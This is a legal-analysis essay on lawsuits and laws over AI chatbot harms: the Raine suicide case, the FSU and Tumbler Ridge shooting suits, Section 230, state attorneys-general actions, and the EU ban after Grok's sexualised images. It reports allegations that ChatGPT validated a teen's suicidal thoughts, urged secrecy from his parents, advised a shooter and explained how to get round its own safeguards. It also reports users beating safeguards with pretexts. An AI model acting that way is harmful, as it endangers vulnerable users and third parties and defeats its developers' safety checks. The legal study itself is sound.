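A California court now has to deal with the misuse defence in a case about a real death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its rules. (In the US, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour. Befrienders Worldwide lists helplines in other countries.)

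### The family's claims and OpenAI's answer

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims for the family. Four challenge ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings, under both strict product liability and negligence. A fifth relies on California's unfair-competition law. The last two are a wrongful-death claim, which seeks compensation for the parents' own loss, and a "survival" claim, which pursues the case Adam could have brought himself.

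According to the lawyers, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. They allege that its replies validated those thoughts, gave him information about methods and encouraged him to hide his plans from his family. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, particularly its memory for personal details, imitation of human empathy, flattery and tendency to prolong conversations.

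They also object to changes in the instructions OpenAI wrote for its models. In 2022 ChatGPT refused to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", though also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The lawyers report that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing is some evidence that the February change contributed, but his condition may have been getting worse anyway.

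OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025, blaming the death on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* that OpenAI cited terms that require a parent's consent for users under 18, forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and forbid bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also argued that Adam had thought about suicide for several years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that other people had failed to respond to obvious signs of distress.

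The public cannot yet check much of this. OpenAI submitted the chat transcripts under seal and reported in a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

In February 2026, the California court coordinated the Raines' case with eleven others as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Judge Stephen Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Coordination put their case on hold until a new judge took over. By 1 December 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in the proceeding that product liability law doesn't cover ChatGPT because it is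 a service. *Garcia* also raised the question of whether product liability law applies, in Florida.

### Was there a rule, and did it bind him?

OpenAI had rules on all three points. The age rule is the simplest, since Adam was 16 and needed a parent's permission. But OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025, after his death, so until then the rule depended largely on teenagers choosing to follow it.

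OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm doesn't clearly cover telling it that you want to die, and OpenAI had instructed the model to keep such conversations going. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, objects that the company accuses Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI can fairly reply that it told the model to listen, not to help, and that its terms plainly forbade requests for practical help.

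The rules of use probably did not bind Adam as a contract, because he was a minor. In California, a minor's right to cancel a contract passes to his heirs or estate if he dies, so the Raines could reject the terms on Adam's behalf, including the clause making users agree to use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". That clause is weak even against adults, because California courts have refused since *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) to let sellers use a contract to avoid strict liability for consumers' injuries.

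Even without a contract, OpenAI can use the terms as evidence of what it had told Adam. A warning on a ladder isn't a contract either, but a jury may ask why someone ignored it. The crisis messages on his screen are stronger evidence than the terms, because he almost certainly noticed them.

### Could OpenAI have expected it?

The five kinds of use that OpenAI lists have different legal effects. "Unauthorized" and "improper" use may show that Adam was partly at fault, which would reduce the award. "Unforeseeable" use could defeat the design claims altogether. That finding would help OpenAI most, but it is also the one for which the company has the least evidence.

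OpenAI had a rule about self-harm and had revised the model's instructions on the subject twice. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family's original complaint also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had picked up more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT had made 1,275. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came six months after Adam's death, so it is better evidence of the scale of the problem than of what the company knew at the time.

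OpenAI could accept all this and still say that it did not foresee a user who would keep getting round its safeguards after so many referrals to help. By the family's own account, Adam easily got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons, such as "building a character". The clinic patient in variant C does much the same by claiming to be writing a short story. If a simple excuse can get past a safeguard, its maker should expect people to make excuses, and a teenager in distress is among the most likely to try.

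The controls OpenAI added later could also help the family. In September 2025 it began notifying parents when a teenager appears to be in distress. California, like the federal courts, bars using later safety measures to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the Raines may be able to present the parental alerts to the jury as a safer design that OpenAI could have used earlier. If it is only a service, they probably can't use the alerts to prove fault.

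### Did ChatGPT's answers contribute, or did earlier causes matter more?

Under California law, the family must prove that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, but not that ChatGPT was the only cause or even the main one. The alleged replies would matter a great deal, particularly those that encouraged him not to tell his parents, because they may have cut him off from the people most likely to stop him.

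OpenAI's best evidence is its count of more than 100 referrals, because a chatbot that repeatedly sends a user to a crisis line is not simply encouraging him. But the count has to be weighed against the rest of the conversations, which by the family's account included thousands of chats. A referral does little good if a later reply undoes it, and only the full transcripts can show how often that happened.

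OpenAI could also draw on the law on suicide. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the legal link to someone else's earlier carelessness. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their 24-year-old son before he took his own life. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a person at risk to a professional. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has no greater duty than a pastor.

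The Raines can answer that they accuse OpenAI of making matters worse, and that a company's duty to sell a reasonably safe product doesn't depend on whether the product resembles a therapist. Courts also treat some defendants differently from the pastors. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court refused to reduce a hospital's liability by blaming a suicidal patient, because preventing self-harm was part of the hospital's job. ChatGPT is not a hospital, but OpenAI had written instructions for these conversations, which most businesses don't do.

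Some families hope to avoid part of this dispute by relying on criminal law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the eight cases in the original motion for coordination use negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness. The motion cites California's ban on aiding suicide. That crime requires deliberate help, which will be difficult to prove against a company that told its model not to enable self-harm.

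Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts raise a serious question about causation, and a jury could conclude that he might have died anyway. But they do not excuse a company that made the danger worse. People are generally liable for the harm they cause even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, so a driver who hits someone with brittle bones pays for the fractures. The argument is also weaker in some of the related cases. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) described seven lawsuits filed that November claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems.

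The bypassing argument also varies from case to case. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, sued in October 2026 over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted. If that is true, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that Mathias had to defeat a safeguard to get them.

If a jury hears the Raines' case and finds ChatGPT partly responsible, it would still have to decide how much of the blame belongs to Adam. California law holds a child to the standard of a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience. The jury could also consider whether a person in acute distress could have protected himself. On the evidence made public so far, the misuse argument seems more likely to reduce the award than to defeat the claim, and OpenAI's chances of winning outright depend more on causation.

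### Section 230 and generated text

OpenAI has one defence that could end the case before a jury considers any of this. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for what other people post. If a stranger gives dangerous medical advice on a forum, a reader injured by following it can sue the stranger but usually not the forum.

The protection has three conditions. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, which OpenAI does. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the material. And the material must come from "another information content provider". A person or company is a content provider if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material.

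The third condition is hard to apply to generated text. OpenAI can argue that a model recombines what other people wrote in response to a prompt the user wrote, much as a search engine builds a page of extracts from other websites. Without the user's prompts, there would have been no conversation. A court that accepted this argument would treat ChatGPT as a sophisticated tool for finding other people's words.

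The family can reply that nobody else wrote the sentences Adam read, and that OpenAI was at least partly responsible for them because it trained the model, chose its tone and gave it instructions for handling the subject. The wording of the statute favours the family here, because partial responsibility is enough to lose the protection. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI which generates new content goes beyond what Section 230 protects. His remark was not a ruling, though, and NBC News called the statute's application to AI uncertain when OpenAI raised the defence.

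The family can also challenge ChatGPT's design instead of its text. This has worked in the lawsuits over social media addiction. Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* quotes Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles court, who explained that Section 230 does not apply unless plaintiffs seek "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist". By that reasoning, the Raines could sue over ChatGPT's memory, flattery and lack of age checks even if its answers counted as other people's content.

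Kuhl's cases also suggest how a judge might handle the product question. In October 2023 she threw out the product liability claims against the social media companies but let a negligence claim continue, according to her *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). Judge Schulman doesn't have to follow her, but the same ruling in the Raines' case would leave them with a negligence claim.

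Not everyone accepts the distinction between content and design. Eric Goldman, who doubted that early wins like *Garcia* would last, wrote in *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”* (2024) that he "vigorously" disagreed with the 2023 rulings and wondered whether they would survive appeal. One objection is that an endless feed of blank pages would harm nobody, so a claim about the feed is a claim about what appears in it. The objection is weaker for chatbots, because when the same company supplies both the feature and the words, there is no innocent host for the statute to protect.

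### A user who broke no rule

The misuse defence is harder to use against someone who simply believed the chatbot. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

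The pastor was an adult asking an ordinary question about his own health, and by his account there was no safeguard to bypass. Of the rules OpenAI cited against Adam, only the one on reliance seems to apply to the pastor. It says users agree not to treat the model's output as their "sole source of truth or factual information". Read strictly, that clause makes trusting the product a breach, even though trust is what makes a chatbot useful and OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to encourage it.

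A jury would probably pay more attention to his symptoms. If he was struggling to breathe, a reasonable person might have called a doctor regardless of what ChatGPT had written. But California allows people to recover damages even when they are more than half at fault. If a jury valued his injury at $1 million and found him 60% at fault, he would still receive $400,000.

He faces a problem that the Raines can partly avoid, because his complaint seems to be mainly about wrong information. US courts have been reluctant to treat information as a defective product, and the readers of the mushroom encyclopedia lost on that point. His lawyers will do better if they can point to a missing safeguard, such as a rule that makes the chatbot tell anyone who reports certain symptoms to seek emergency care. The spiritual guidance may also help them, because a chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, can adapt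 its reply to a pastor's faith, which could make him more willing to rely on it.

A user can therefore be careless without misusing the product, and the product may still have failed a user who broke several rules. Adam's rule-breaking looks worse than the pastor's trust, but the pastor was an adult who could have phoned a doctor, while Adam was a child whom the chatbot allegedly discouraged from telling his parents.

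### The attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the suits as separate but coordinated, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September.

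The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not, in breach of consumer-protection laws that forbid businesses to mislead customers. Their examples include help with suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and replies that reinforced users' delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and that some also want limits on self-improving AI.

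This approach avoids much of the argument in *Raine*. A state that sues over a misleading claim generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so a user's earlier illness matters far less. Section 230 is also a weaker defence, because OpenAI's advertising is its own speech. A user's breach of the terms may help the states. They point out in their complaints that some safeguards are easy to get round, and every teenager who does so with a simple excuse is evidence that the product was less safe than parents were led to believe.

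OpenAI can dispute what it promised. Courts often treat vague praise as sales talk that no sensible customer takes literally, and "safe" can mean safer than rival products rather than free of danger. OpenAI's terms also warn users not to rely on the answers. These arguments should work better against broad slogans than against specific claims, such as the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, which the states cite. A parent may well take an age rating literally, and few parents will have read the terms that qualify it.

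OpenAI also points to what it has done since. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, and in Platformer's report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it described its protections for young people as "industry-leading" while conceding that no system can be perfect. Better protection now may lead a court to order fewer changes, but it does not make the company's earlier statements true.

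Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. The money at stake could still be large. The suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so if a court counted 10,000 misled households as separate violations, the maximum would be $100 million in that state alone. But civil penalties normally go to the state, so a family seeking compensation for a death will usually have to bring its own lawsuit and face the misuse defence there.

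## When a user harms someone else

Adam Raine and the Florida pastor used ChatGPT themselves, so OpenAI can argue that their conduct contributed to the harm. It can't make that argument about someone shot by a ChatGPT user, because the victim never accepted its terms or broke any rule. Instead, the developer blames the user. It can argue that the user's crime broke the legal link between the chatbot and the harm, or that the developer had no duty to protect the victim from the user.

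### When a crime breaks the link

A superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, even though the earlier wrong helped cause the harm. A deliberate crime is the usual example. Under the Second Restatement, though, a crime is not a superseding cause if the defendant's conduct was careless because such a crime was likely.

Two California cases about stolen vehicles show the difference. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the state's Supreme Court held that a car owner who had left the keys in the ignition was not liable when a thief injured someone. In *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), the same court allowed a claim over a two-ton truck that workers had left overnight, unlocked and with the keys inside, in a neighbourhood where theft was likely. The workers had more reason to expect a theft than the car owner did.

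Developers train models to refuse requests for help with violence because they expect some users to make them. If a jury finds that a developer did this training carelessly and a user commits a shooting, the developer will struggle to argue that the shooting was a superseding cause, because violence by users is the risk that made the training negligent. The developer has a stronger argument that it owed no duty of care.

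### The therapist's duty

US law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim.

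*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims and 17 that only permit it. California's statute is narrower than the original *Tarasoff* ruling, because it applies only when a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. Whether the victim could be identified also mattered in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. He killed a neighbour's son, and the court held that the county had no duty to warn such a large and vague group.

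Lior argues that the duty to warn could extend to AI companies and might even suit them better than therapists, who must break strict confidentiality to give a warning. But a therapist has a few dozen patients and is trained to judge them, while a chatbot company has far more users and no such training.

The duty to protect also applies to only one kind of claim. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court required a special relationship before a defendant must protect someone from a danger it did not create. A company that contributes to the danger owes ordinary care even without one. Families who accuse a developer of failing to call the police therefore need a special relationship like the one in *Tarasoff*, but families who accuse its chatbot of helping a gunman may not.

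### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, on when and where he would find the most potential victims and on which gun and ammunition to use. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that authorities also say the chatbot told him an attack could attract more media attention if it involved children.

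Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint, *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, also named Ikner as a defendant. Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins filed suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman in the same court, and Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

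OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Its argument about knowledge seems good, since no public report suggests that its staff had reviewed Ikner's account before the shooting. Joshi's public answer is about risk in general. She said "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had happened before.

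Florida precedent supports both sides. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a state appeals court refused to hold even a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a patient's victim, which helps OpenAI. But in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" must take reasonable care. The families can argue that their complaint is about ChatGPT's answers, and that OpenAI could have prevented those without warning anyone.

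OpenAI also argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. A librarian who says when the student union is busiest has done nothing wrong, and a developer that refused every such question would fail millions of honest users. But the argument about factual information is weaker when one person asks about crowds, weapons and news coverage in turn, because a careful human helper would notice the pattern. It is weaker still when the answers are tailored. In a newer suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him, which would be hard to call factual information.

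Free speech is another defence. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the First Amendment protects even speech in favour of violence unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Joshi replies that OpenAI cannot use the amendment to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her best precedent may be *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a contract killer had followed a published manual for hit men. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, reasoning that detailed instructions for a crime can amount to aiding it. However, the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and its usage policy forbids criminal use.

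There were no reported court rulings on these arguments by early December 2026. The closest decision came in Florida's separate consumer-protection suit, which a federal judge sent back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, ten months after the Florida shooting, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

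OpenAI had flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence, and employees had debated whether to tell the police. They decided against it because the content did not meet the company's threshold, which according to Lior requires evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. She then opened a second account. After the shooting, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

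Victims, relatives and the province have sued OpenAI in federal court in California. Thirty of the suits were filed in one week in September, after mediation failed, and the province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from the talks (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and aiding and abetting the shooter. Mother Jones, an American magazine, has reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get round its own safeguards and improve an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer.

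A less redacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public on 7 December. OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's special duty to warn, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version, said she would switch to another AI model, and then cut her use by more than 90%.

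The refusals help OpenAI show that its safeguards often worked, but the plaintiffs can argue that refusing her requests 1,800 times gave the company plenty of warning. The drop in use is better evidence for OpenAI, because it suggests that ChatGPT had little to do with her final preparations. But it does not answer the complaint about June 2025, when a report might have led police to her months before the attack.

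It is uncertain whether the police would have stopped her, and OpenAI has used that point to argue for a different court. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the officers, mental-health providers and school officials whose evidence matters are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company as saying that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating its own companies.

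The choice of court could decide how much the families receive. Canada's Supreme Court limits compensation for pain and suffering to somewhat under C$500,000 in today's money, and British Columbia doesn't compensate relatives for grief. Canadian judges are also cautious about imposing duties to control other people. In *Rankin v. J.J.* (2018), the Supreme Court found that a garage that left a car unlocked with the keys inside owed no duty to a teenager hurt after he and a friend stole it. The evidence showed that theft was foreseeable, but not that dangerous driving of the stolen car was. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could answer that what OpenAI had read was about violence, so nobody had to guess the danger.

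In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, chiefly of operational guidance on weapons (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. This matters for any duty to warn, because a company arguing that the Act stopped it from reporting a user would first have to show that the Act applies. Corley did not rule on whether OpenAI owed the victims anything. But she called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental-health problems a central issue, so she is treating the dispute as about more than whether OpenAI should have called the police.

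### Should knowledge decide?

OpenAI knew about a particular person in the Canadian case, while in the Florida case it seems to have known only that some users are dangerous. If general foreseeability were enough to create a duty to warn, a company with hundreds of millions of users would always have one, because a few of those users are almost certain to commit violent crimes.

Invented figures show what such a duty would involve. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, of whom 100 will carry out a serious attack. A filter detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. The company would report 80,000 harmless people to the police along with the 90 dangerous ones, or almost 900 false alarms for each real threat. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the harmless users and none of the dangerous ones, 800 false reports would remain, about nine for each real one. Actual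 reviewers would do worse, since even trained therapists predict violence badly. Still, a duty that starts when a person has reviewed an account is far more workable than a duty to predict who is dangerous.

Under the rule of negligent entrustment, a person can be liable for harm if they supply a dangerous thing to someone they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court applied this rule to a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. Negligent entrustment is also the first claim in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), brought by a woman who says that a ChatGPT user harassed her. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes her allegation that the defendants had information about the danger and "chose not to intervene". A court would have to decide whether a chatbot account is dangerous enough to be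 compared to a rifle. Most accounts plainly aren't, but one that someone has already used to rehearse shootings is a closer match.

What a company knows is hard to define when software monitors its users. Lior describes a suit against Google in which the company's systems had flagged a suicidal user's account 38 times in five weeks, but no one had restricted it. Counting only human review as knowledge would discourage monitoring, but Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, and they could use the "should know" part of the older rules to do so. Many serious flags on one account could count as notice even if no employee opened it.

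But knowledge of a particular user shouldn't decide every claim. Product design affects all users, and courts judge it by what the maker could foresee. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a man was severely injured when a driver hit his car, allegedly while using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed. Georgia's Supreme Court held that Snapchat's maker owed a duty to design against such foreseeable dangers, although it had no knowledge of this particular driver. California's courts have been stricter with plaintiffs. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime hit a family's car and killed a child. The family argued that Apple already had a patent for locking the app while people drive, but an appeals court held that Apple was not liable for failing to include such a lock.

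It makes sense for courts to require proof of knowledge for claims that the company should have acted against a particular user, and to judge the chatbot's answers by ordinary foreseeability. Under this approach, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a serious claim about the decision in June 2025, though they must still prove that a report would have made a difference. The Florida families would have to win on their claims about ChatGPT's design. Courts can avoid treating every harmful answer as a design fault by asking what the model should have detected from the conversation at the time.

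### Other tools that criminals use

The US Supreme Court has recently protected three other kinds of supplier from liability for their customers' wrongs, and developers will rely on all three decisions.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute, alleging that the companies had aided the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the companies' general awareness that terrorists were among their billions of users was not enough. The decision is a serious obstacle to the aiding-and-abetting claims over Tumbler Ridge.

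However, the Court stressed that the platforms had treated the terrorists like everyone else and had no special dealings with the attacker. A chatbot composes its answer for the person who asked. If the chatbot did advise Van Rootselaar on evading its safeguards, it helped her much more directly than a recommendation algorithm would have. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the company had a guilty state of mind, and its system's 1,800 refusals suggest that it did not willingly help her.

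In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, because being indifferent to a customer's crimes is different from wanting them to succeed. Mexico needed to allege aiding and abetting because a 2005 statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, blocks most suits over the criminal misuse of guns. AI developers have no such statute, so the decision helps them against claims of complicity but does not affect ordinary negligence claims. The families can also point out that gun makers asked Congress for protection because the courts' own rules hadn't given them enough.

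*Cox v. Sony* (2026) goes furthest in protecting companies that know about their users' wrongdoing. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox many notices identifying subscribers who pirated music, and Cox kept many of them connected. The Court held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement, which a plaintiff can show by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve known infringers was not enough. OpenAI could argue that knowing about one violent user shouldn't be enough either.

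That would extend the decision a long way. *Cox* interprets copyright law, where the harm is lost revenue, and cutting off an account takes away a whole household's internet access. Reporting a user who writes about shootings does far less harm relative to what it might prevent. Cox also only carried files that other people had made, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. All three decisions concern when someone shares responsibility for another person's wrong, not when a company is liable for its own carelessness, so negligence is the stronger claim in both sets of shooting suits.

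### Writing the rule into statute

Legislators could give developers protection that these precedents don't. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national AI law, one of which would stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The wording leaves open whether "penalise" covers only fines or also damages awarded to victims. On the broader reading, the Florida families could lose their state-law claims, even if the developer's staff knew exactly what the user was planning. The gun statute is more carefully drafted, with an exception for negligent entrustment. Congress has not enacted the White House's recommendation.

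Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, already shields defendants from liability under its own provisions when another person uses their system in a way the Act prohibits. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so the shield does not stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

An Illinois bill from 2026, Senate Bill 3444, would go much further. It would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. Oddly, the families of eight people killed in a school could still sue for ordinary carelessness under the bill, but the families of 100 could not. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, and it seems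 to have stalled.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, took the opposite approach and would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the system. A Senate committee held it for further study. Even this bill would have done little for shooting victims, because it was aimed at harm that the user neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen.

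## The EU ban on AI-made sexual images

While US legislators argue over whether developers should be liable for their users' wrongs, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, part of the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026, and a company can break it without wanting anyone to make such images. Lawmakers added it after users of X, Elon Musk's social network, spent weeks getting its chatbot Grok to undress people in photos.

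### Grok in early 2026

X introduced a feature for altering pictures and videos in late December 2025. Users soon found that Grok would, after a short request, edit a stranger's photo to show the person without clothes. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes millions of sexualised images, mainly of women and girls.

The best-known measurement comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in 11 days. From this it estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that 23,000 of those appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding, because the estimate is based on about a hundred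 images in the sample and the group also counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised. The group did not examine the prompts, so it could not tell how many of the adults had consented. But even if only a tenth of the 3 million were unlawful, Grok was producing more than 27,000 unlawful images a day.

X first blamed its users, warning that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users who ask for such images deserve blame, but Grok produced each picture and posted it in public. X could also have switched the feature off at any time, unlike the maker of a photo editor on someone's home computer.

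On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. Less than a week later it said that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), Wired magazine still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website in June, and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. Some of those images may date from before January, so they are better evidence of slow removal than of failing filters.

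The UK media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened another that month under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It had not finished by early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules on AI or should enforce the ones it has. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, xAI. They accuse it of misleading consumers about safety, and Virginia alleges that it allowed the images because it saw "a market opportunity for more profits". Clubic reports that SpaceX had already estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than 460 million euros in its stock-market listing documents.

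### Which images the ban covers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, which covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity. The ban does not apply if the person has explicitly consented to that particular use of AI. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

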